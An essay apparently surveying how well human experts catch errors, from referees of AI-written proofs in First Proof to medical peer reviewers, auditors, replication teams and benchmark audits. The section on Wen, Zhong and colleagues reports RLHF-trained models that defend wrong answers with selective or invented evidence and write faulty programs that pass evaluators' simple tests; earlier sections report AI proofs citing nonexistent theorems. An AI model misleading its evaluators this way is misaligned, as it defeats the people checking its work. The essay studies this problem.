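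Referees rarely find a definite error. Greiffenhagen reports that they more often reach a step they can't follow and don't know whether the problem lies in the proof or in their own understanding. One referee reported a gap in a proof but said they did not know how serious it was. Another withdrew an objection in the second round of review, unsure why they had made it.

Authors can often fill such a gap with a few more lines, but sometimes the question exposes a real flaw. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he emailed Wiles a stream of questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one led to a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed it when he heard Wiles present the proof in a lecture course, and found it only when he had to follow every step as a referee.

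Sometimes neither side can settle whether a proof is correct. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they doubted that it was correct but could not find a mistake. An editor asked for opinions on another paper and received no replies, then learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found an error. A record of verdicts would not show whether these readers' doubts were justified.

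### Trust in the author

Readers also accept gaps because they trust the person who left them. For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university about short proofs from an introductory course. The researchers first showed each mathematician three proofs with some details missing and said a colleague had presented them in a lecture. Later they showed the same proofs again and said a student had written them.

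Most of the mathematicians accepted a proof when they thought it was a colleague's and became more critical when they thought it was a student's. One said she had read the colleague's version assuming it would be correct. Another approved of a gap because it would make students think. All nine could follow the proofs despite the omissions, so failure to understand a step does not explain why they became stricter.

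That strictness may have been reasonable, because a student's proof is also evidence of what the student understands. When a reason is missing, a marker can't tell whether the student left it out because it was obvious or because they didn't know it. The mathematicians' standards also depended on the course. Davies and colleagues report that one was happy with serious gaps in an advanced course if students had the right idea, but wanted "crystal-clear arguments" in an introductory course on proof.

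The design has other limits. The colleague's version always came first, so some mathematicians may have noticed more problems because they were reading the proof a second time. All the gaps were harmless, so the interviews can't show whether trust makes readers miss fatal ones.

Journal referees usually know who wrote a paper, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that this affects how carefully they read it. Referees check new authors' work more closely because those authors have no record of correct work. They check a well-known author's work less closely, although this trust often applies only to the author's fields of expertise. Some authors have a reputation for sloppy papers, and an editor may hear about it before choosing a referee.

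Editors defended this partly as a way to save referees' time. Suppose that 10% of papers by unknown authors and 2% of papers by trusted authors contain serious errors. If referees catch half of the flawed papers in the first group but only a fifth in the second, serious errors will remain in 5% of the first group and 1.6% of the second. The trusted authors' papers are still less likely to contain serious errors, even though referees miss a larger share of the flawed ones.

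Trust protects least against subtle mistakes by good mathematicians. One editor described papers by very good mathematicians on difficult, technical topics, in which everyone expects the theorem to be true but the proof fails in a deep and subtle way. The author's reputation, the plausible result and the difficulty of the details give a referee reasons to accept the faulty step.

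## Expert refereeing of proofs written by AI

Journal referees often decide how closely to read a paper based on what they know about its author. This works poorly for AI systems, because the same system can solve one research problem and then base its solution to the next on a made-up theorem. First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, has given mathematicians AI-written proofs three times since February 2026.

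### Two doubtful proofs in the first batch

Eleven mathematicians ran the first batch as an informal experiment. They posted ten lemmas (intermediate results) from papers they had not yet released, gave anyone a week to prove them with AI, and then released their own proofs on 13 February 2026. OpenAI published attempts at all ten the next day. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six had a high chance of being correct "based on feedback from experts". One of the six was the attempt at problem 2.

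By 20 February OpenAI believed that this attempt was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community changed the company's view. This change took at most six days, but mathematicians rarely check a new proof under such good conditions. The organisers already had a correct solution to the problem, and other mathematicians were reading the attempts at the same time.

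OpenAI does not say how thoroughly its experts read the attempt at problem 2, so the experts may have missed the error or never reached it. For some problems, OpenAI also used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts. Picking the most convincing attempt makes a correct proof more likely, but if every attempt is wrong, it tends to select the one whose error is hardest to see.

A doubt about a proof by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's AI agent, lasted longer. Aletheia seemed to have solved six of the ten problems, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that experts disagreed about one of the six. The article appeared after First Proof announced its second batch on 14 March, so about four weeks of public scrutiny had not settled the question. It does not name the problem or describe the objection, so the experts may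 have disagreed about whether the proof contained an error or about how serious a gap was.

Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the results had been difficult to check and that some mistakes were of a kind he would not expect from any human who understood the words in the proof. Fluent use of advanced terms is decent evidence that a human author is competent, and experts save time by relying on it, but they can't do so with AI systems. In the same article, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that two typical faults of AI systems are citing a published result as if it were stronger than it is and making a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness" and used human referees for the next batch.

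### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves and collected 39 proofs. Two or three specialists reported on each proof without knowing which system had written it. The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026, read about three proofs each and received modest research funding. Journal review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

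In their reports, the referees compared the AI proofs with the human solution, which they could not do for an open problem. For yes-or-no questions, knowing the answer was enough to expose two attempts to prove a false statement. The human solution was less useful for judging proofs that used a different approach.

The editors then gave each proof a single verdict. They rated five as essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, and these 17 passed. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19. A proof with an error or a gap needed only minor revisions if the referee decided that a specialist could be trusted to fix it without further review. A proof that was comprehensible and mathematically correct could not fail because of bad writing or missing citations.

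The editors' summaries describe few disagreements. The table lists those, along with points that the editors attribute to a single referee.

| Proof | What the referees reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, ProofCouncil | One referee wanted minor revisions to the wording. Another rated the proof essentially flawless but noticed that its outline of the strategy was misleading or even false. | Minor revisions |
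| Problem 2, UCLA | One referee found a step unclear, but it followed immediately from a textbook formula. | Minor revisions |
| Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | All three recommended rejection. The editors explain the serious error in one referee's words. | Reject |
| Problem 8, ProofCouncil | The referees debated whether a major gap called for major revisions or rejection. | Reject |
| Problem 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | All three recommended major revisions, but one considered the proof close to rejection. | Major revisions |

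None of these disagreements was about whether a proof should pass, but some answers were borderline. Scientific American put ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's score at four to five correct answers, and the editors judged five correct in their final verdicts.

The referees' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked in isolation. They had to make their own judgments but could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification. A referee who asks a colleague why a step follows also draws the colleague's attention to that step, so we can't tell from the final reports what each referee would have missed alone.

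Reading several proofs of the same result probably helped the referees too. For problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system relied on similar pairs of lemmas that did not appear in the papers they cited. A referee who caught this in one proof would have known to look for it in the other.

Finding the error in problem 5 required specialist knowledge. The problem is to determine whether a version of the heat equation with random disturbances can have more than one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. ChatGPT's proof needed a certain property to hold from every starting state, but the theorem it cited guarantees this only from almost every starting state. The exceptions have probability zero under the known invariant measure, but a second one could be concentrated entirely on them, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

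ChatGPT's proof described this property as the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Their summary quotes only one referee on the error, so the other two may have found it independently or learned of it from that referee.

Even proofs that passed could be hard to check. All three referees found the UCLA system's solution to problem 6 correct. One rated it essentially flawless on a technical level, but warned that its tangled and unmotivated arguments made it quite difficult to check line by line. The referees' agreement is good evidence that the proof is correct, but specialists could still miss an error in a proof they struggle to check.

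### Careful on easy steps and vague on hard ones

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI proofs tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult ones. One proof explained the obvious fact that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at problem 8 was generally lucid and spent a long time on easy material, but its crucial step was one vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important works unrelated to the claim. In another system's attempt at problem 6, the referees found no mathematical errors until the end, where an unjustified claim was supposed to complete the proof.

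Unlike these AI proofs, proofs by mathematicians usually leave out what a specialist can fill in and explain what is new or difficult. Careful treatment of small steps therefore suggests that a mathematician has also dealt with the large ones, but it was not evidence of this in the AI proofs.

A mostly careful proof with one fatal gap is especially misleading to a reader who samples steps instead of checking them all. Suppose the proof fills 12 pages, the limit First Proof set for AI solutions, and the gap is on one of them. A reader who checks three pages at random has a 25% chance of seeing the gap. Otherwise, the reader sees three pages of careful work and becomes more confident in the proof.

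A reader who finds no faults on a few pages may become far too confident that the proof is right. Suppose the reader starts by giving a 12-page proof a 50% chance of being wrong, and assumes that a wrong proof would have faults on half its pages. After finding no faults on three pages picked at random, the reader would lower that chance to about 8%. If wrong proofs actually have only one bad page, the chance is still about 43%.

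Referees tend to look closely where the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. This works well for finding gaps in vague paragraphs, but less well when the gap is behind a precise citation, as in problem 5, because the referee has to know what the cited theorem states or look it up.

Some false citations were easier to spot. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, probably because a published result that closely matched an unpublished problem was suspicious.

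### Penalties for wrong proofs in the third batch

First Proof graded its third batch at a two-day meeting of 30 reviewers on 8 and 9 October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This makes it easier to see which proofs contained errors than in the second batch, where a proof with bad citations and one with a small mathematical error could both receive "minor revisions".

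First Proof (2026) also introduced negative scores to give systems a reason to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Siege, a system provided by Anthropic, withheld five of its ten answers, and three of the five it submitted were correct. ProofCouncil got nine out of ten right, GPT-6 Astra seven, a system called MerLean four, and one built on an open-weight model none.

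The reviewers therefore graded 45 proofs, of which 22 (49%) were not correct by this standard. In the second batch, 22 of 39 (56%) failed. Referees who know that errors are common have good reason to read warily, and anonymous grading meant they couldn't relax when they reached a proof by the best system. A mathematician who uses only ProofCouncil might see one wrong proof in ten at this level of difficulty, and may catch a smaller share of those errors than the referees caught in a mixed batch.

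### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

The referees' final reports can't show how often a single expert overlooks an error, but a much larger collection of easier proofs provides some evidence. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their countries' selection for it. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level, though from difficult competitions, and the judges had an official solution when available.

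Only 114 of the more than 1,700 wrong proofs that the researchers analysed included a warning that the AI system could not solve the problem.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had missed an error. Clearer instructions could not have prevented these disagreements, since the judges applied the same standards.

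Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the agreement rate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. If p is the chance that a judge is wrong, and the two judges' mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 0.05 across all verdicts, but the miss rate on wrong proofs could be higher. Suppose 600 of 1,000 proofs are wrong, close to the share in the corpus, and judges never object to a correct one. Each judge would then have to miss about 9% of the wrong proofs for the judges to disagree on 96.

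The assumption that the judges err independently is the weaker one, because an error that is hard for one judge to see is usually hard for another. Suppose 60 of the 600 wrong proofs contain an error that no judge can see. Both judges accept those 60, which counts as agreement. To produce the same 96 disagreements, each judge would have to miss about 10% of the other 540. The miss rate for all wrong proofs would then be about 19%, but the judges would still agree 90.4% of the time, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine the miss rate.

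Dekoninck and colleagues compare GPT-5's reported accuracy of 89.3% as a judge with a human baseline of 90.4%. But the human figure measures agreement between two people, not accuracy. GPT-5's figure also measures agreement with human verdicts, so an AI judge that found an error the human grader had missed would be marked wrong.

Teaching assistants also miss errors in proofs that students have written. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked three graduate and three undergraduate assistants to grade 30 submissions from a computer science course that required proofs. One graduate and one undergraduate graded each five-part submission. They disagreed on 20 of the 150 marks for solution quality, often because one of them had missed an error. The study does not report whether graduates missed fewer errors than undergraduates.

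An AI grader in the same study disagreed with the assistants more often, for a different reason. It often identified the same mistakes but penalised them more heavily, and it objected when students skipped steps the course allowed them to omit. A clearer marking scheme would reduce disagreements over standards, while a second reader is more useful for catching errors the first one missed.

The referees at Harvard had the mathematical skill to make fewer such mistakes, but their discussions may also have resolved such disagreements before anyone recorded them. A referee who has overlooked an error will usually accept it once a colleague points it out. Referees can still debate how serious a gap is after they have all seen it, as with ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8. The referees believed that its unproved claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

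### Showing judges a list of possible problems

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs for the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them a summary of each proof written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The summaries flagged possible gaps and missing steps without giving a verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them much more efficient and more accurate at detecting errors.

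To test whether the summaries biased the judges, the researchers compared human verdicts with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change. The rate of agreement did not differ significantly, so they concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. This is weak evidence, since the researchers adjusted the mix of problems throughout the project and the judges were gaining practice. The comparison also doesn't show whether the judges caught more errors. Testing that would require randomly assigning summaries to proofs with known errors.

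Summaries could also make it harder to find the errors they do not flag. In the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers caught far fewer cancers when the software had left them unmarked. A judge who finds every flagged step sound may not check the others. The risk is probably greater when the model that wrote the summary also wrote the proof, because o4-mini judged its own proofs less accurately (81%) than those of three other models (83% to 87%). Dekoninck and colleagues did leave the summaries out of their experiments on selecting the best of several proofs, where o4-mini already selected the proofs.

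### Corrections after publication

Later readers can find errors that referees missed, and OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts have depended on such readers from the start. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that by 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. They note that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

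Even the results with a complete Lean proof still need someone who understands the problem to check that the formal statement matches the original. Leech and colleagues write that nobody had yet confirmed this. If a definition is slightly wrong, Lean may certify a valid proof of a different theorem. Comparing the two statements is much less work than checking the whole proof, but an expert can overlook a plausible error there too.

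The number of corrections counts only the errors readers have found, so it depends on how much they have read. If the 17 faulty proofs came from different manuscripts, 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released have a known faulty proof. But if mathematicians had closely read only 100 manuscripts by then and found all 17 there, the rate in that group would be 17%. Even that rate would leave out any errors the readers missed.

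## Known errors in journal manuscripts, audits and replications

Researchers have given professional reviewers medical manuscripts, audit files and published social science containing known errors, then counted how many errors the reviewers found. The errors came from people rather than AI systems, but the reviewers were doing their usual kind of work.

### Nine major errors in a medical paper

In 1998 the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 203 reviewers a made-up manuscript full of major and minor errors. KevinMD (2013) cites this as evidence that physicians don't always review scrupulously. A later trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, recorded which kinds of error reviewers missed and whether training helped.

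For that trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and sent the papers to reviewers several months apart. The reviewers had three weeks for each paper, were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

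Schroter, Black and colleagues report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were especially likely to miss errors in the study's context. A reviewer can check the randomisation in any trial report by habit, but may need outside knowledge to see a problem with its context.

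These figures may understate what the reviewers could have found because, as Schroter and colleagues point out, some may have stopped looking once they had enough errors to reject the paper. This explanation doesn't apply to reviewers who did not recommend rejection. They found fewer errors than those who did, and under 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

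Most reviewers still reached the right verdict. Among those without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they found an average of only 2.13 major errors in it. If a paper has nine major errors and a reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each one independently, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of finding a reason to reject it. If the paper had only one such error, the same reviewer would miss it 71% of the time, and three such reviewers would all miss it about 36% of the time, or more often if they tend to overlook the same errors.

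### What training and seniority added

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper | Recommended rejecting second paper | Major errors found in third paper |
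|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |

Two to three months after training, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors in the second paper than untrained reviewers did. On the third paper, about six months later, the gap was smaller and no longer significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' scores on the first paper. The effect on willingness to reject lasted longer, with 91% of the self-taught group recommending rejection of the third paper, compared with 74% of the untrained group.

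Training may have lowered the criterion more durably than it improved discrimination, but the trial can't confirm this because it included no sound paper.

Training did not make reviewers spend much longer on a paper either. Trained reviewers averaged 117 minutes and untrained ones 109, a difference that *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* treats as no effect. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* bases its estimate of error detection on a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. Those numbers closely match those in the third BMJ paper, so the review probably doesn't add independent evidence on error detection.

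*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted better ratings. The ratings are only a rough guide to how often reviewers catch errors, because an editor who hasn't noticed an error can't mark a reviewer down for missing it.

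Reviewers also seem to look harder at results they find less welcome. Emerson, Warme and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reviewers of the no-difference version detected more errors, gave its methods lower marks and were less likely to recommend publishing it. Both groups presumably had much the same knowledge, so the paper's conclusion changed how much of that knowledge they used or how readily they objected.

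### Auditors inside and outside their industry

The BMJ trial can't show how much knowledge of a subfield helps, because Schroter and colleagues deliberately chose papers on medical records and communication, topics relevant to every area of health care. Auditing allows a more direct test because large accounting firms organise their auditors by industry. Researchers can give trained auditors a file from their own industry or from another one. If auditors catch fewer errors in the unfamiliar industry, weak credentials or a lack of general auditing experience are unlikely to explain the difference.

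*Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) tested how well auditors of two ranks detect errors. In an audit, a senior reviews the working papers that document the checks, and a more experienced manager then reviews them again. The study distinguished mechanical errors, such as a wrongly copied figure, from conceptual ones, such as a test that doesn't address the real risk.

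Within their own industry, audit seniors detected more mechanical errors than managers did, and managers detected more conceptual errors. Outside their industry, the auditors were not effective at detecting errors and this difference between ranks disappeared, so managers' extra experience did not make up for unfamiliarity with the industry.

Owhoso and colleagues also compared real teams with "nominal" teams, created by pooling the errors that a senior and a manager had found separately. Within their industry, the nominal teams caught more mechanical errors than the real teams and about as many conceptual errors. Outside it, they caught more of both. Managers may check routine details less carefully when they know a senior has already reviewed the file, though the comparison doesn't establish the reason for the difference. For organisations that have two people check the same AI answer,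 the result favours having each person read it separately first.

Hammersley (2003), in *Pattern Identification and Industry-Specialist Auditors*, found a similar advantage for specialists in the right industry when auditors had to recognise a misstatement from a pattern of clues. These specialists could interpret even a partial set of clues, while specialists in a different industry missed the problem even with the full set. This suggests that the second group had enough information but didn't see what the clues meant together.

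Industry knowledge can also make an auditor less suspicious. *Encouraging Professional Skepticism in the Industry Specialization Era* (2017) reports experimental evidence that specialisation inhibits some aspects of professional scepticism, because specialists know many innocent explanations for unusual figures. Suppose a retailer's stock jumps in November. A specialist may assume the retailer is stocking up for Christmas and move on, while an outsider might ask to see the goods. The specialist will usually be right, but fictitious stock would look the same in the accounts.

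Some auditing skill carries over between industries. NC State describes a study of 2,047 publicly traded companies from 2003 to 2015 that found signs that task expertise matters in a part of auditing that is fairly uniform across sectors. The study judged audits by how often companies later had to amend their statements, so an audit that missed an error counted as a success if nobody discovered the error later.

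Specialising by type of error seems less useful than specialising by industry. In a study described in the Journal of Accountancy, 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm reviewed hypothetical working papers. Those given a specialised review took longer and had a higher error rate than those who reviewed everything. An auditor who looks only for mechanical errors may lack the context that makes an odd figure stand out. It would therefore be risky to conclude from the results of Owhoso and colleagues that seniors should check only the arithmetic and managers only the reasoning.

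### Replication teams with and without ChatGPT

Social scientists often publish their data and code so that other researchers can rerun the analysis and look for mistakes. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether ChatGPT helps with this work. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received one of 12 studies from leading journals in economics, political science or psychology.

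Every team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from an article, search for errors and propose further tests of the findings. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, mainly with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The 35 AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves.

The organisers had found the errors during earlier work, rather than planting them, and kept them out of public view until the events. An error counted as major if it could affect the claims under test, for example by altering one of the main variables.

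| Team | Teams | Major errors found, average | Minor errors found, average | Teams that reproduced the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 94% |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 0.74 | 1.40 | 91% |
| AI-led | 35 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 37% |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. After adjustment for the event, the software and the teams' size and seniority, the difference was about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). They found somewhat more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

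On average, the teams missed 84.6% of the known errors. By the adjusted figures, human-only teams found about 22% of them, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. The difference between the first two was not significant. This measure counts major and minor errors together, so the extra minor errors that AI-assisted teams found may have hidden part of their shortfall on major ones. The list contained only errors the organisers had found, so the teams' true miss rate could be higher.

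The teams also made an average of 0.68 false reports each, compared with about 1.9 reports of genuine errors. If the counts don't overlap, roughly a quarter of their reports were mistaken. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in false reports between the three kinds of team, so there is no sign that the human-only teams caught more major errors just by reporting errors indiscriminately.

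It is less clear why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have spent their attention on ChatGPT's suggestions and read less of the code. But the teams that used ChatGPT most found more errors than those that used it least, the opposite of what simple over-reliance would produce, although the difference was not significant. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers proud of their coding may have tried harder without AI, or that teams with ChatGPT felt less responsible for the result. Human-only teams that worked in Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than every other group, so the human-only teams' average advantage may come largely from a few papers or from people who knew that program well.

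The models are now more than two years old, and Brodeur and colleagues consider the AI-led results a lower bound, so those results give little idea of what a current system would catch. The human-only teams, whose performance doesn't depend on the model, missed more than three-quarters of the known errors.

### What carries over to grading AI work

Journal reviewers judge whether a paper deserves publication, so they can reasonably stop at the first fatal flaw. Auditors review working papers to make sure the checks behind an audit are sound, so finding errors is central to their job. The replication teams caught a smaller share of errors than the BMJ reviewers, even though they were explicitly told to search for errors and had the code and data. They also had up to 21 hours of combined working time, compared with about two hours for a BMJ reviewer.

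That does not mean that searching is worse than judging merit, because the replication teams also had two other tasks. The errors they were searching for were real mistakes that the original authors and the journals had missed, while Schroter and colleagues chose flaws that a reviewer of clinical trials ought to recognise. Nobody in either experiment earned anything for finding an error, whereas some schemes pay people who find errors in published papers.

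Anyone who plans to correct a long AI answer and use it needs to find all its serious errors. A grader's record of correctly rejecting papers, like that of the BMJ reviewers, is weak evidence of how safe the corrected answer would be.

The auditing results probably apply best to AI errors, because they concern what the reviewer knows rather than who made the error. An economist checking an AI-written analysis of hospital costs may be like an auditor who specializes in banks checking a hospital's accounts, and general competence would not make up for unfamiliarity with how hospitals record costs.

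Catch rates measured on human work may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in AI work. People who make a mistake often leave other signs of trouble, such as a clumsy explanation, inconsistent notation or untidy code, which help a reviewer find it. Fluent AI text may contain the same mistake without those signs. None of these experiments tested this hypothesis. The BMJ papers may already resemble fluent AI text in this respect, since Schroter and colleagues inserted their errors into text that authors and editors had polished for publication. Some reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles and assumed that they must be good. A direct test would put the same errors into a researcher's draft and an AI-written version of it, then compare how many of the errors specialists catch in each.

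## What more time per item does to detection

The replication teams had far more time than the BMJ reviewers, but their jobs were too different for the comparison to show much about the value of time. A fair test would compare people who check the same kind of work at different speeds. Even then, the result would mean different things depending on whether an experimenter imposed a time limit, graders chose how long to look, or an employer raised the number of items each person had to check.

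### Why slow graders can look worse

Graders spend longer on items they find hard, so the review times they choose for themselves are easy to misread. Suppose graders check 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. They spend two minutes on each obvious error and catch 90, then spend six minutes on each subtle one and catch 40. If they had stopped after two minutes on the subtle errors, they would have caught only 20, so the extra four minutes doubled the catch rate. Yet the records show a catch rate of 90% for short readings and 40% for long ones, which could wrongly suggest that reading slowly causes misses.

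Graders also tend to stop once they have found an error, so they usually spend less time on items where they catch one than on items where they find nothing. Catches would therefore be associated with shorter review times even if all the errors were equally hard to find. Comparing different graders' average times can instead make extra time look more useful than it is, since conscientious graders may both read for longer and know more.

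Experimenters can avoid these problems by setting the time themselves. In the first experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), the same participants made AI-assisted decisions with and without time pressure. The researchers measured accuracy, response time and overreliance on the AI. They expected time pressure to increase overreliance when people saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, but not necessarily when they saw it afterwards, because that order slows people down and had reduced overreliance in earlier research.

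In pilot studies, many participants reported either ignoring the AI or relying on it heavily. The researchers therefore also planned to test whether people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the experiment would do so again in the second. If people divide this way, the average effect of a time limit may apply to few of them, because a longer limit would not help someone who copies the AI's answer after ten seconds.

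### Three minutes per answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators a few minutes per item and compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards a language model for answers that people approve of, usually by using a program that imitates their judgments.

In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write tests for it.

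The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers much harder to catch. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65%, and in another it rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose by about 18 percentage points. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise.

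After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues trained the models by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The models therefore learned to pass the kind of tests evaluators usually wrote.

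The time limits were the same before and after training, so the experiment can't show how many more errors evaluators would have caught with more time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Evaluators would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish one in three minutes, so they had to search for the relevant parts. More time would probably have helped them notice invented evidence. It would have helped with the programs only if evaluators had used it to write harder tests.

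Giving more time to the people whose judgments train the model may not solve the problem either. One version of the reading task based its reward on judgments by people told to do their best without a time limit, and the other on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. Misses rose by about 24 percentage points in both. But this is weak evidence about patient human judges, because the models may have exploited faults in the programs that imitated those judges.

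In later experiments, tutors and radiologists saw explanations from stronger AI systems, and the results were mixed. Neither experiment compared a model before and after training on human approval, so they can't show whether the effect Wen and colleagues found is larger or smaller in newer systems.

### Five minutes for an exam question

Organisations also limit checking time because they have too much to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions for AI systems. Specialists submitted questions with answers and explanations, and reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields scored the submissions. The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes, and they did not expect reviewers to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five.

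About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. Two four-minute reviews of each would take about 1,700 hours, while two one-hour reviews would take 26,000. The reviewers were checking answers written by people, but, as graders of AI work often do, they had to judge specialised answers that they could not quickly work out for themselves.

The organisers' selection method made a short review riskier. A question reached the reviewers only if leading AI systems failed to answer it. This favours questions with a wrong official answer, because a system that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. Suppose each attempt was a different question, 5% had a wrong official answer, and all 3,500 of those got through. Questions with wrong official answers would then make up 27% of the 13,000 under review, compared with 5% of those submitted.

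In July 2025, researchers at FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using their own AI agent and independent specialists. According to Ríos (2025), peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the first figure at about 29%.

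Phan and colleagues replied with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question to which even one expert objected would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer others had doubted. Phan and colleagues also pointed out that some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not be able to confirm. Others ask only for the most plausible of the listed options.

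The reply gives good reason not to treat every objection as an error. But the process let each question's author respond to objections, and a confident author can persuade a reviewer to drop a valid one. Even the organisers' estimate of 15.4% for the whole public set would mean about 385 disputed questions.

A later check of the whole benchmark, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The researchers counted ambiguous questions, faulty explanations and notation errors as defects, so these figures do not mean that almost three-quarters of the official answers were wrong. But on questions where the researchers judged the wording or the official answer to be wrong, AI systems scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the corrections, because many of their supposed errors had been errors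 in the answer key.

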